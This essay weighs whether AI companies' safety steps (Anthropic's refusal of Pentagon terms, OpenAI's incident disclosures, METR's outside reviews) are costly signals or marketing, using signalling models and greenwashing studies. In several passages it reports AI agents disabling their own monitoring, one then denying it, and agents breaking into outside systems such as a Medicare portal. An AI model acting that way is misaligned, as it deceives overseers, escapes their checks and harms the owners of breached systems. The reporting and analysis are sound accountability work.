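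In a 2007 survey of greenwashing, the environmental marketing firm TerraChoice examined 1,018 products that made green claims. Lyon and Maxwell report that the firm concluded all but one made claims that were false or might mislead. An accusation that fits nearly every product is little help to shoppers choosing between two brands of paper. TerraChoice's narrower finding, that 57% of the products advertised one green feature while ignoring other environmental harms, is more useful because shoppers can learn from it what to ask about.

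A suspicion that nobody can disprove may still be true. Some companies would warn, reassure or keep quiet depending on which was most profitable, and people who distrusted tobacco companies on principle did better than people who believed their advertisements. A thoughtful cynic can also accept everything Popper said and judge a company by its conduct under pressure, when keeping a promise would hurt its business, rather than by its statements. This is a good answer to Popper, and it makes the cynic's view testable if the cynic says beforehand what conduct would count in the company's favour. Anthropic refused the Department of Defense's terms in the same month that it dropped its promise to stop unilaterally. Someone who treats the broken promise as proof of bad faith and the refusal as publicity is making opposite actions fit one theory, as Adler's follower did with the two men.

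## Telling a costly commitment from marketing

Economists have a theory of when actions are better evidence of sincerity than words. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence asked how employers can identify productive workers when every applicant claims to be productive. He argued that education can sort them, even if it teaches nothing useful, as long as it is easier for productive people to get.

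In Spence's example, a less productive worker is worth 1 to an employer and a more productive worker is worth 2. An amount of education *y* costs the less productive worker *y* in effort and money, but costs the more productive one only *y*/2. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least a certain amount of education and 1 to everybody else. If they require 1.5, the less productive worker would spend 1.5 to earn 1 more and so doesn't get the education, while the more productive worker spends 0.75 to earn 1 more and does. Any requirement between 1 and 2 separates the two kinds of worker, because a lower one is worth meeting for both and a higher one for neither.

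Costly signals of safety are often easier for sincere AI companies to send, because those companies have already done the safety work and have less for an inspector to expose.

### How disbelief removes the reward

Suppose 100 AI firms can each let an outside reviewer inspect their safeguards. Half of the firms are sincere about safety. The inspection is allowed by 60% of the sincere firms and 10% of the insincere ones.

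| | Sincere firms | Insincere firms | Chance that such a firm is sincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the step | 30 | 5 | 86% |
| Doesn't take it | 20 | 45 | 31% |

Suppose also that being fully believed is worth $30 million to a firm, in customers, recruits and easier dealings with governments, and that partial belief is worth a proportional share. Taking the step raises the audience's belief in the firm's sincerity by about 55 percentage points, which is worth about $16.5 million. If the review costs a typical sincere firm $15 million, the firm gains about $1.5 million. Most insincere firms would lose money, because they would also pay for whatever the reviewer found.

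If the audience calls every such step marketing, a $15 million review does nothing to improve its opinion of a firm, so only firms that value the review for itself go ahead. The audience was wrong about 30 of the 35 firms it dismissed, and its false accusations left most of those 30 with no reason to invite a reviewer.

A few cynics can make the step unprofitable. If a tenth of the audience ignores it, the reward falls to about $14.8 million, below its cost. The margin in this example is deliberately thin, and a step that cost $10 million would remain profitable until about 39% of the audience ignored it.

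People also lose information about the firms that do nothing. If only five sincere firms still get a review, 45 sincere and 50 insincere firms go without one. A firm without a review then has a 47% chance of being sincere, up from 31%, so the absence of a review is hardly evidence of insincerity.

A review is also worth less when insincere firms can easily copy it. If half of them found a friendly reviewer who never reported anything bad, a review would raise the audience's belief only from 44% to 55%, and would be worth about $3 million. A critic who exposes the friendly reviewer helps the sincere firms. The harm comes from critics who don't check whether a reviewer is friendly.

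### Four tests

The most obvious test of a signal is its cost to the company, minus whatever the company gains. The cost also has to be voluntary, because outsiders can learn little about a company's values from something it had no choice about. Dario Amodei's list of things Anthropic did for safety at its own expense is a good place to look for signals, but Mowshowitz thinks other legitimate considerations forced the company to do several of them.

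A signal should also be hard to reverse. CSET's 2023 brief *Decoding Intentions* describes two kinds of cost besides sinking costs and tying hands. Installment costs come later, as when a company agrees to ongoing verification of its AI systems. Reducible costs come up front but may shrink over time, as with investment in interpretable AI models. Reducible costs are probably the weakest evidence of the four, since an insincere company might make the same investment expecting a better product.

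The brief also considered how companies had released their language models, and treated Anthropic's delay in releasing its first Claude chatbot as a signal of restraint. Helen Toner, one of the brief's three authors, was on OpenAI's board, and the New York Times reported that Sam Altman complained to her that the brief criticised OpenAI and praised a competitor. The release of Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 showed that the restraint was easy to reverse.

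Outsiders should be able to verify that the company did what it said. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, a theoretical paper from 2023, calls the underlying problem "fakeability", meaning how hard it is to send the signal successfully without doing what it stands for. The paper also examines how a signal's meaning changes over time under perverse incentives. Publishing a safety framework was unusual in 2023, but by 2026 Californian law required large developers to have one, and having one no longer distinguished a company.

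Finally, a signal is stronger if the company bore a loss that its rivals did not. If every AI company does the same thing in the same month, the most likely explanation is a new law or a demand from customers. This test doesn't measure whether the act is useful. Seat belts kept saving lives after every car had them, though by then they were weaker evidence of a carmaker's values.

Promises do badly on most of these tests. In 2023, AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing their models and protecting them from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies on what they had disclosed about keeping these commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over 50%. On protecting model weights, 11 of the 16 scored zero. Those zeros may exaggerate the failure,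 because a company could protect its weights well without disclosing how. But a promise is of little use as a signal if outsiders cannot see whether the company keeps it. Anthropic's promise to stop unilaterally was much more specific, but the company could still drop it in February 2026 because nobody else had the power to enforce it.

Three episodes from 2026 do better, though none of them passes every test.

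| | Cost to the company | Hard to reverse | Outsiders can check | Rivals escaped the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms | High | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI publishes 19 cases of misbehaviour by its AI agents | Moderate | Yes | Partly | No |
| Anthropic lets outside reviewers in | Moderate | No | Partly | Mostly not |

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company wanted assurances that the department wouldn't use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the department wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. After the talks collapsed and OpenAI made its own deal, the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk,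 which restricted the use of Claude by the military and by defence contractors in their work for the Pentagon.

The department had relied on two legal designations, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck one of them down, calling it "unlawful retaliation" and finding that Anthropic's products were no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering a further appeal.

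The contract was a small sacrifice, since its full value was about a quarter of one per cent of what Anthropic raised from investors that November. The designation was potentially much more expensive because it affected other companies' decisions about Claude. The total is hard to estimate because a contractor that drops a supplier needn't announce it. A loss is evidence of sincerity only if the company foresaw it. Amodei had said publicly before the talks collapsed that the department was threatening the designation, so Anthropic knew roughly what it was risking.

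Anthropic's fight with the US government brought it real gains. Claude rose to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps in the days after the talks failed. The company also employs many people who left OpenAI over safety, and losing them might have hurt it more than losing the Pentagon as a customer. A cynic could therefore call the fight a publicity move, but a company that wanted only publicity could have found it without fighting a government that buys from it and regulates it.

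*Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, an essay in the business newsletter Stratechery, offers a better cynical reading. It accepts that Anthropic's leaders believe what they say about safety. But it notes that their policies keep turning out to be good for business, which it calls "the most beautiful coincidence in the world", and compares the company to Apple, which presents self-interested decisions as services to its users. For example, when Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it began keeping all customers' data for 30 days, even for businesses whose data it had promised not to keep. Anthropic said it needed the data to stop people from bypassing the model's safeguards and wouldn't train on it, but the essay predicts that it eventually will.

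The essay's other example is Fable 5, which deliberately gave some users worse answers about building advanced AI. Anthropic at first planned to hide this from those users, and expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After complaints, it switched to openly passing such requests to a weaker model. Stratechery argues that the original plan confirmed the fear behind the Pentagon's supply-chain designation, because it showed that Anthropic was able and willing to secretly alter its models to get its way.

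That is a serious point about whether a military should depend on Claude, but it is weaker evidence about why Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms. The refusal cost money, so it doesn't fit the pattern of convenient policies. Stratechery instead attributes it to a wish for power, saying that Anthropic thinks it should have the final say over how people use its AI. The expense alone shows that Anthropic valued something above the contract, but not what that was.

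The terms Anthropic sought are more helpful. It asked for two exceptions and was otherwise prepared to supply the military, whereas a company that mainly wanted control would probably have sought a general right to approve or refuse uses. The hidden changes to Fable 5 look more like an attempt at control. But a sincere company might also want control if it thought everyone else would be careless.

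The refusal is therefore strong evidence that Anthropic meant what it said about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, but weak evidence about its other promises, one of which it dropped the same month. Anthropic could still accept "all lawful purposes" in return for the removal of the designation, and that would make the cynics' case much stronger. Their case weakens with each month that the company keeps refusing and remains under the designation.

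### OpenAI's nineteen cases

By 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its AI agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). Four days later it described two cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's own safety monitoring. One of them then falsely denied doing so. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

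Admissions like these depart from the usual selective disclosure. OpenAI can't take them back, and customers, regulators and competitors can use them against it. California's SB 53 requires developers to report certain serious incidents to the state, but that is different from telling the public. OpenAI's admission that it couldn't explain an agent's behaviour is especially hard to read as advertising, since an AI company's customers pay for software that does what they ask.

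One cynical reading is that OpenAI may be showing off how capable its agents are, as critics suspected of its account of GPT-4. This fits an agent that outwits its monitors better than one that breaks into a medical database, which nobody would choose to advertise. In June an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare portal, and the government didn't hear about it until September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, by Information Age (2026), reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

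OpenAI may also have published what was going to come out anyway, since the government involved in the Medicare breach would eventually have said something publicly. Three months is a long time to wait before telling the owner of a breached system, and the delay weakens OpenAI's claim to openness more than the breach does. The likelihood of exposure is a weaker explanation for why OpenAI disclosed misbehaviour inside the company, which outsiders had little chance of discovering.

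The hardest interpretation to rule out is that OpenAI published the mild cases and withheld the worst. Readers can't tell from a list of 19 how many incidents there were, or how hard anyone looked for them. OpenAI could address this by describing how it searched, as Anthropic did for a similar problem.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude broke into other people's systems during tests of its hacking skills. Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents in July. It then found a fourth in transcripts the search had missed. So it ran a wider search of about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing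 else as severe.

Readers know from this account roughly how much Anthropic checked, and that its first attempt failed. They still have to trust its judgement of what counted as severe, and accept that one Claude model can reliably report another's misconduct. The counts of four incidents and 19 cases don't establish that OpenAI's agents behave worse, because the companies were counting different things. OpenAI's disclosures also don't show that it is more open than Anthropic, its main competitor, which was publishing embarrassing incidents in the same months.

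OpenAI may benefit from publishing its list of incidents. A company that has already admitted problems looks better when somebody else finds the next one, and a few customers may prefer a supplier that admits mistakes. According to the theory, a sincere company needs such benefits, so they count against OpenAI's sincerity only if a company with much more to hide could have gained them just as easily. Such a company could have done so if nobody audited its list. Concealment would be much riskier if an outside reviewer could compare OpenAI's internal record of incidents with the published list.

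### Letting reviewers in

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has been doing something like this at Anthropic. In September 2026 Amodei promised to give a team of outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that the company can make them remove certain sensitive findings.

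SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers no, and gives four reasons:

- METR's staff are too close to the companies. METR itself has disclosed that some of them have strong social ties to AI companies' employees, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees.
- It is tiny. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands.
- It isn't financially independent. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which is worth a lot of money. It also received $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. The programme's money came from Coefficient Giving, a funder whose main donors have invested in Anthropic and whose former chief executive now works there and is married to Anthropic's president.
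- Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes, which no bank can do to its supervisor.

These are good objections, and the last seems to me the most important of them to anyone using the access as a signal.

A company that dislikes what it hears can go back to reviewing itself. SE Gyges also calls the comparison with bank supervisors "a malicious lie", but the evidence about friendships and funding doesn't support that claim about motive.

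METR's published work is better evidence of its independence than its social life is.

| Review | What METR saw | What METR concluded |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026, on the risk that AI automates research | Anthropic's February risk report and some non-public material | Risk was very low, but the report's evidence was inadequate |
| 20 October 2026, on misaligned behaviour | Anthropic's internal August risk report only | Risk was probably low, but the report was "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" |
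| 5 November 2026, on the risk that AI automates research | The private August report and extensive other data | Risk was low, but models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold |

In May, METR (2026) criticised a survey of Anthropic's staff for its small sample and its wording, and found that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion on the report alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including METR's own tests of the model.

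Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked under older terms that let Anthropic veto or redact the review, though it did neither. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have assumed.

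A cynic can point out that METR has agreed with Anthropic's conclusion every time, and that criticism of the reasoning does little harm to a company that can still advertise the verdict. The timing also helped Anthropic, which announced the new access five weeks before its shares began trading. But a reviewer that existed to reassure investors would probably not have told them that the company's safeguards weren't the main reason for the low risk. The reason METR gave instead will stop applying as models improve. The cynic will have been right to worry if METR keeps reaching the same verdict after that without much better evidence from Anthropic.

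The November work shows what access can reveal. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public sentence was true, but it made a borderline result sound comfortably below two, and outsiders could not have known that without seeing the private report.

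METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could speed up other developers. That reason is sensible on safety grounds but also serves Anthropic's commercial interests, much like its reason for making Fable 5 less helpful to competitors. METR had secured the right to say when redactions affected its findings, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust.

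Rivals have accepted some of the same scrutiny. Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in an earlier METR pilot, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and several companies have since signed a White House accord that promises outside evaluation. Giving reviewers access therefore does little to set Anthropic apart, but it is still useful. Anthropic found the fourth of Claude's break-ins while gathering transcripts to show METR, after its own search had missed it.

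Anthropic could make the access a much stronger signal by giving up the power to end it. A contract could run for several years and require the company to publish its reasons if it ended the access early, or Congress could require review by outside evaluators that Anthropic doesn't choose. The company's leaked draft bill would have made review compulsory, but it let evaluators certify themselves and let companies pay their own evaluators, terms an insincere company could accept almost as easily as a sincere one.

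## Why accused organisations disclose less

The best evidence on how accusations change what companies publish comes from studies of greenwashing. Researchers have examined environmental reports for decades, while AI safety reports have existed for only a few years. Some companies respond to accusations by publishing more, including bad news. Others stop talking about the good things they do, which management researchers call strategic silence and journalists call greenhushing.

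The oil companies BP and Exxon show why silence can be tempting. At the Johannesburg Earth Summit in 2002, activists gave BP a mock award for best greenwash because its "Beyond Petroleum" campaign advertised its renewable energy and left out its oil exploration. Lyon and Maxwell point out that Exxon attracted less attention from activists, even though it was one of the loudest sceptics about climate change. They also cite interviews in which many managers worried that publicising their good works would look self-serving.

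### When a good reputation makes silence pay

Lyon and Maxwell built a mathematical model of this problem in 2011. A firm has two activities, such as two factories. Each is either a success worth *u*, with probability *r*, or a failure worth *d*. The manager learns each result early with probability θ, and can publish or withhold it but can't fake it. Everybody learns the results eventually, but the manager wants a high share price in the meantime, perhaps because his pay depends on it.

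The activists in the model object to hypocrisy rather than pollution. They punish a firm only if it publishes a success while hiding a failure it knows about. The punishment costs the firm *P*, and α is the chance that the activists catch the firm and make it pay, so the expected cost is α*P*. The most a firm could gain by hiding a failure is *u* − *d*. Lyon and Maxwell call the ratio of the two η:

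η = α*P* / (*u* − *d*)

Their main result, Proposition 1, describes what a firm does when it knows of one success and one failure.

- If η is zero, every such firm publishes the success and hides the failure.
- If η is between 0 and ½, firms with a low *r* publish both results, firms in the middle publish only the success, and firms with a high *r* publish nothing. Firms near the boundaries between these groups choose at random between the two neighbouring strategies.
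- If η is between ½ and 1, no firm publishes only the success every time, but some still do so some of the time. Firms with a low *r* publish both results, and firms with a high *r* publish nothing.
- If η is 1 or more, nobody publishes only the success. Firms with *r* below 1/(2 − θ) publish both results, and firms above that line publish nothing.

Firms with good reputations disclose less than firms with bad ones. Investors already expect a well-regarded firm to succeed, so it gains little by proving one success and loses a lot by admitting a failure. If investors already expect a firm to fail, admitting a failure does little further harm, and proving a success helps it a great deal.

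Suppose *u* is 1, *d* is 0 and θ is 0.5. A strong firm has an *r* of 0.9 and a weak one 0.3, and each knows of one success and one failure. The table gives each firm's share value for each disclosure it could make, with no penalty and with an expected penalty of 1.

| What the firm publishes | Strong firm, no penalty | Strong firm, penalty of 1 | Weak firm, no penalty | Weak firm, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
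| Only the success | **1.82** | 0.90 | **1.18** | 0.30 |
| Both results | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | **1.00** |
| Nothing | 1.64 | **1.55** | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Without a penalty, both firms publish only the success. Investors know that some firms that publish a single success are hiding a failure. Of the strong firms that do this, only about one in eleven is hiding one, and the other ten don't know their second result. Investors therefore value the strong firm at 1.82, although it is worth 1. Among weak firms that publish a single success, seven in seventeen are hiding a failure, so investors pay only 1.18.

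The penalty stops both firms from hiding only the failure. The weak firm now publishes everything, because investors would value it at only 0.35 if it said nothing. The strong firm publishes nothing, and investors still value it at 1.55 because they assume that a silent firm with its reputation probably hasn't learned its results yet. The activists have ended greenwashing at both firms but learned more about only the weak one.

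Some evidence supports the half of the model in which pressure leads firms to disclose more. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989, the major oil companies doubled, on average, the space their annual reports gave to environmental issues, according to a 1992 study that Lyon and Maxwell cite. Exxon had to tell its shareholders about the spill, but the other companies had more choice about what to report. Investors already thought of oil companies as dirty, so these firms resemble the weak firm in the example.

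### When accusers hit honest firms

In Lyon and Maxwell's model, activists sometimes miss a guilty firm but never punish an innocent one. The calculations that follow, which are not in their paper, extend the model to include false accusations.

Consider an honest firm that knows of one success and hasn't learned its other result. It publishes the success and hides nothing, but outsiders can't see that. Suppose activists wrongly punish it with probability β, so its expected penalty is β*P*. Suppose also that the expected penalty for real greenwashing stays at 1 and that investors don't change how they interpret silence.

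If the strong firm publishes its success, investors value it at 1.90, which is 1 for the success plus 0.9 for the activity nobody knows about yet. Silence is worth 1.55. The firm therefore goes silent once β*P* passes about 0.35. The weak firm would be worth 1.30 if it published and 0.35 if it didn't, so it keeps publishing until β*P* reaches about 0.95. (That figure falls to about 0.87 if investors expect weak firms with mixed records to keep quiet, which makes little difference to the comparison.)

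Since α*P* is 1, a β*P* of 0.35 means that activists punish honest firms about a third as often as they punish guilty ones. The strong firm would keep disclosing if activists were much more accurate than this. If they were only slightly less accurate, the strong firm would stop disclosing, even though it is the most likely to have good news, while the weak firm would continue.

The silence can also outlast the accusations that caused it. Once investors realise that honest strong firms are keeping quiet, they think better of silent firms, and the value of silence rises from 1.55 to about 1.75. A β*P* of only 0.15 is then enough to keep the strong firm quiet. Disclosure might therefore not improve even if critics became more careful and halved their false accusations.

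Disclosure also depends heavily on how much investors think a firm knows. Suppose θ rises from 0.5 to 0.9 because the firm has installed a thorough system for measuring its own pollution and investors know about it, so silence now looks like concealment. With a penalty of 1 for greenwashing, the strong firm with a mixed record publishes both results, because silence is worth only 0.95. The honest strong firm that knows of one success now keeps publishing until β*P* reaches about 0.95 instead of 0.35.

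Lyon and Maxwell therefore suggest that governments encourage companies to adopt such measuring systems. In their model, no firm would choose one for itself, because it could then no longer claim ignorance. They cite a study from 2000 in which many American companies avoided ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, because they wanted to limit public access to internal information. Fear of accusation can therefore make a company reluctant to gather information about itself as well as to publish it.

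### Companies that hid an award

The clearest study of strategic silence is by Chad Carlos and Ben Lewis, management researchers at Brigham Young University, who summarised it in LSE Business Review's *Strategic silence* (2018). They studied companies listed in the Dow Jones Sustainability Index, a prominent list of environmental leaders, and searched the companies' sustainability reports, press releases and regulatory filings from 1999 to 2014 for any mention of their membership.

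The main problem in studying silence is that a company that hides a good deed usually leaves no evidence of it. Carlos and Lewis's clever design solves this because they knew from the index which companies had something to boast about, and could check which of them had publicised it.

Most companies came to publicise their membership in the index, with the share rising from 15% in 1999, when the index was new, to 78% by 2014. The exceptions tended to be companies that had recently had an oil spill, an environmental lawsuit or some other embarrassment, though the summary doesn't give the size of the difference. The chipmaker Advanced Micro Devices was a member for 14 years in a row and reported this in its yearly sustainability report, except during two years when it was fighting a lawsuit over plans to build a campus in an environmentally sensitive area.

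Carlos and Lewis conclude that these companies feared being called hypocrites. That is plausible, but a company in a lawsuit may also keep quiet because its lawyers tell it to, or because its embarrassed managers would rather not discuss the environment at all. The study shows which companies went silent and when, but Carlos and Lewis had to infer why.

In Lyon and Maxwell's model, activists punish only concealment, so a firm can protect itself by publishing its failures. Carlos and Lewis's finding is more discouraging, if they are right about the motive. The oil spills and lawsuits in their study were already public, yet the companies still didn't think it safe to mention an award. They seem to have expected critics to attack the contrast between the award and the accident, even if the companies had hidden nothing.

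### Companies that understated their record

A company can also publish figures that make it look worse than it is, which Kim and Lyon (2014) call "brownwash" in *Greenwash vs. Brownwash*. They studied 54 American electricity companies in a voluntary government programme that let participants report on individual projects. They compared the greenhouse gas cuts each company reported between 1995 and 2003 with its actual cuts, which they calculated mainly from the fuel it burned. The companies had to certify their fuel figures to a federal regulator and faced penalties for errors.

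For each company and year, Kim and Lyon subtracted the actual cut from the reported cut and divided the result by the reported cut. A company that reported a cut of 100 tons but made a cut of 150 would score −50%. Scores near zero were the most common, and the median was an overstatement of 5.5%, but many companies understated their cuts.

Companies were more likely to understate their emissions cuts after their states had deregulated electricity, which ended the guaranteed return on their investments and made them more dependent on shareholders. Among deregulated companies, those with lower profits understated more. Kim and Lyon argue that these companies were hiding their environmental spending from investors who would have considered it a waste, and cite other studies in which share prices fell by about 1% after companies announced voluntary cuts. Fear of environmentalists doesn't seem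 to explain the understatement.

The size of this effect is very uncertain. In one version of the analysis, a $1 billion fall in a deregulated company's profits was associated with 15.7% more understatement. In another, the figure was 133.4% in a state with average membership of the Sierra Club, a large environmental group.

Scrutiny seems to have made the published figures more accurate. Growing companies tended to exaggerate their cuts, but much less in states with more Sierra Club members. Scrutiny from environmentalists also seems to have slightly reduced understatement rather than caused it, though this evidence was weaker.

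Kim and Lyon could study only companies that had joined the programme, which complicates their findings. In earlier work, they had found that pressure from environmental groups made companies less likely to join. The companies outside the programme had reduced their emissions, so activists may have frightened cleaner companies into silence. Or those companies may have sensibly avoided a programme whose loose rules made everybody's claims look suspect.

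### Greenhushing and its doubters

The word "greenhushing" became popular after surveys by South Pole, a Swiss climate consultancy that also develops carbon offsets. The Japan Times (2022) reported that South Pole had surveyed 1,200 large companies in 12 countries, all of which had promised to reach net-zero emissions. Most had also set targets based on climate science, but 23% didn't plan to publicise them.

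In a later survey of more than 1,400 companies, most companies in each of nine industries, out of 14, said they were deliberately saying less about climate, according to Green Lodging News. TriplePundit reports that well over half of those that admitted to greenhushing blamed changing regulations. Oil companies and environmental-service companies listed scrutiny from investors, customers and the media among their top reasons. Some companies said they lacked good enough data or clear guidance on how to make a green claim.

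The later survey was anonymous, which probably made people franker, but nobody checked their answers. A company with a weak climate plan might also prefer to say that it stayed quiet for fear of criticism.

NewClimate Institute, a research group that assesses corporate climate plans, doubts that the trend exists. It has examined the strategies of more than 70 major companies since 2022 and found no sign that they were retreating from clear, well-supported claims, though several were dropping bad ones. The food company Danone, for example, stopped calling brands such as Evian carbon neutral and made a more specific promise to cut methane from fresh milk by 30% by 2030.

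This correction is useful because critics of greenwashing want companies to withdraw misleading claims, so those withdrawals should not count as a cost of accusation. But NewClimate Institute studied what a small group of very prominent companies published, and it would have had trouble spotting a good project that a company never mentioned.

Broader figures are inconclusive. Jones reports in *Emission Impossible* that 84% of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, disclosed a climate target in 2025. But a survey by the consultancy BCG (2025) found that the share of companies fully reporting their greenhouse gas emissions had fallen from 10% in 2023 to 7%. Such a fall may have causes other than accusations. Companies in Singapore have also become less open about their targets, and a delay to compulsory climate reporting may have contributed, according to Eco-Business'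 *Fewer Singaporean firms are declaring sustainability targets amid delayed reporting rules*.

### Canada's greenwashing law

The timing is much clearer in Canada's case. In June 2024 its parliament passed a law requiring companies to back up environmental claims about their business with an internationally recognised method. The law also gave private parties a way to bring cases from June 2025.

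The Pathways Alliance, which represents Canada's six largest oil sands producers, deleted everything from its website and social media before the law took effect. In the notice that replaced the content, Pathways Alliance (2024) called the deletion "a direct consequence of the new legislation" and said it had nothing to do with whether the group believed its claims. National Magazine reports that other fossil fuel companies followed.

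The threat of private lawsuits was enough to reduce disclosure. According to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, nobody had brought a private greenwashing case under the new provisions by November 2025, five months after such cases became possible. In Lyon and Maxwell's model, too, a firm reacts to the penalty it expects, which it may never face.

Greenpeace instead called the deletions the most powerful evidence that Canada needed the law. On this view, an honest industry would have left its claims up and defended them. Corporate Knights' *Canada’s new greenwashing ban rattles fossil fuel industry* reports that the Competition Bureau was already investigating Pathways over its environmental claims, which helps Greenpeace's case.

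But a company whose claims were true might also have deleted them if it couldn't tell which methods a tribunal would accept. Pathways deleted everything at once, so outsiders can't use the deletion to tell which of its statements were true. Both sides treat the deletion as proof of what they already believed.

The Canadian government at least partly sided with the companies in its 2025 budget, saying it would remove parts of the law, including the rule about recognised methods. According to CKOM, a Canadian radio station, the government wrote that the provisions were having "the opposite of the desired effect", with some parties slowing or reversing their efforts to protect the environment. If that is true, it is much more harmful than some empty web pages. But the government would also say this if the industry had lobbied it successfully.

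### Scrutiny that produced franker reports

The largest study suggests the opposite. In *The globalization of corporate environmental disclosure*, Marquis, Toffel and Zhou (2016) report that scrutiny makes companies less likely to publish harmless facts while hiding damaging ones. The published paper, *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, covers 4,750 public companies with headquarters in 45 countries between 2004 and 2007.

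Each company's score for selective disclosure is the share of its environmental figures that it published minus the share of its environmental damage that those figures covered. If a company publishes figures for eight of its ten pollutants, but the other two cause half the damage, it has published 80% of the figures and revealed 50% of the damage, so its score is 0.3.

Companies that did more damage had lower scores, meaning they were less selective. This was especially true in countries with many environmental groups, or with strong civil liberties that let citizens and journalists criticise business. Marquis and colleagues explain that dirty companies attract more attention, so they run a greater risk of being caught. The number of environmental groups had a clear effect only on the dirtier companies.

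This finding is compatible with the idea that accusations cause silence, although it seems to contradict it. Lyon and Maxwell also predict that pressure will reduce selective disclosure, and that firms with bad reputations will respond by becoming more open. The finding and their predictions could conflict only over firms with good reputations, and the score can't show whether those firms went quiet. A company that publishes nothing has published 0% of its figures and revealed 0% of its damage, so it scores zero, as does a company that publishes everything.

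Marquis and colleagues checked whether leaving out companies that published no report had distorted their results, and found nearly the same pattern. Scrutiny therefore very likely improved the reports that companies did publish, but the check doesn't show how many companies published no report because of scrutiny.

The greenwashing research is more encouraging for critics than the word "greenhushing" suggests. Pressure on companies with poor records mostly seems to work. The evidence that pressure silences good companies consists of a plausible model, one careful study of an award, and surveys in which companies explain their own silence.

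### What carries over to AI companies

Lyon and Maxwell assume that a firm can prove whatever it publishes. This is nearly true of a utility's emissions, which anyone with the fuel figures can calculate. An AI company can prove that it ran a test and got a certain score, but it usually can't prove that its model will behave safely next month. This should make honest AI companies easier to silence. They gain less by publishing, since readers rightly discount what they can't check. Critics will also more often miss real concealment and accuse companies that have hidden nothing. If critics accuse guilty and innocent companies equally often, the accusations penalise publishing good news, whether or not a company has hidden anything.

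AI companies also know less about their products than a utility knows about its chimneys. A company may publish a good test result in good faith, and its model may then do something dreadful that no test had covered. Lyon and Maxwell explain that a later failure can't show that the company knew about the problem when it published, though critics will be tempted to say that it must have. Somebody has to inspect what the company knew at the time to establish that, as METR has begun to do at Anthropic.

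Judging by hindsight would also change which companies go quiet. In the earlier example of honest firms that know of one success, the strong firm's unknown activity has a 10% chance of failing and the weak firm's has a 70% chance. If critics punished every firm that published a success and later had a failure, the weak firm would go silent once the penalty passed about 1.4, and the strong firm once it passed about 3.5. So an AI company with a worse record, which critics might have pushed into publishing more, could instead decide that publishing nothing is safer.

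The AI cases described earlier fit the greenwashing research only loosely. xAI published its report on Grok 4 after rivals had attacked it for launching without one. Lyon and Maxwell's model predicts this response from a weak firm, though the criticism may not have been the reason xAI published. Anthropic looks more like a strong firm, which the model predicts will keep quiet about a mixed record, but it disclosed Claude's break-ins. OpenAI also disclosed its agents' misbehaviour.

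One possible explanation is that everybody knows these two companies test their AI systems heavily. In the model, that makes silence look like concealment, so a strong firm publishes its failures. Laws on incident reporting and the risk of leaks would also push companies to disclose.

Criticism made Anthropic more open in one case, when complaints led it to drop its plan to weaken some of Fable 5's answers without telling users.

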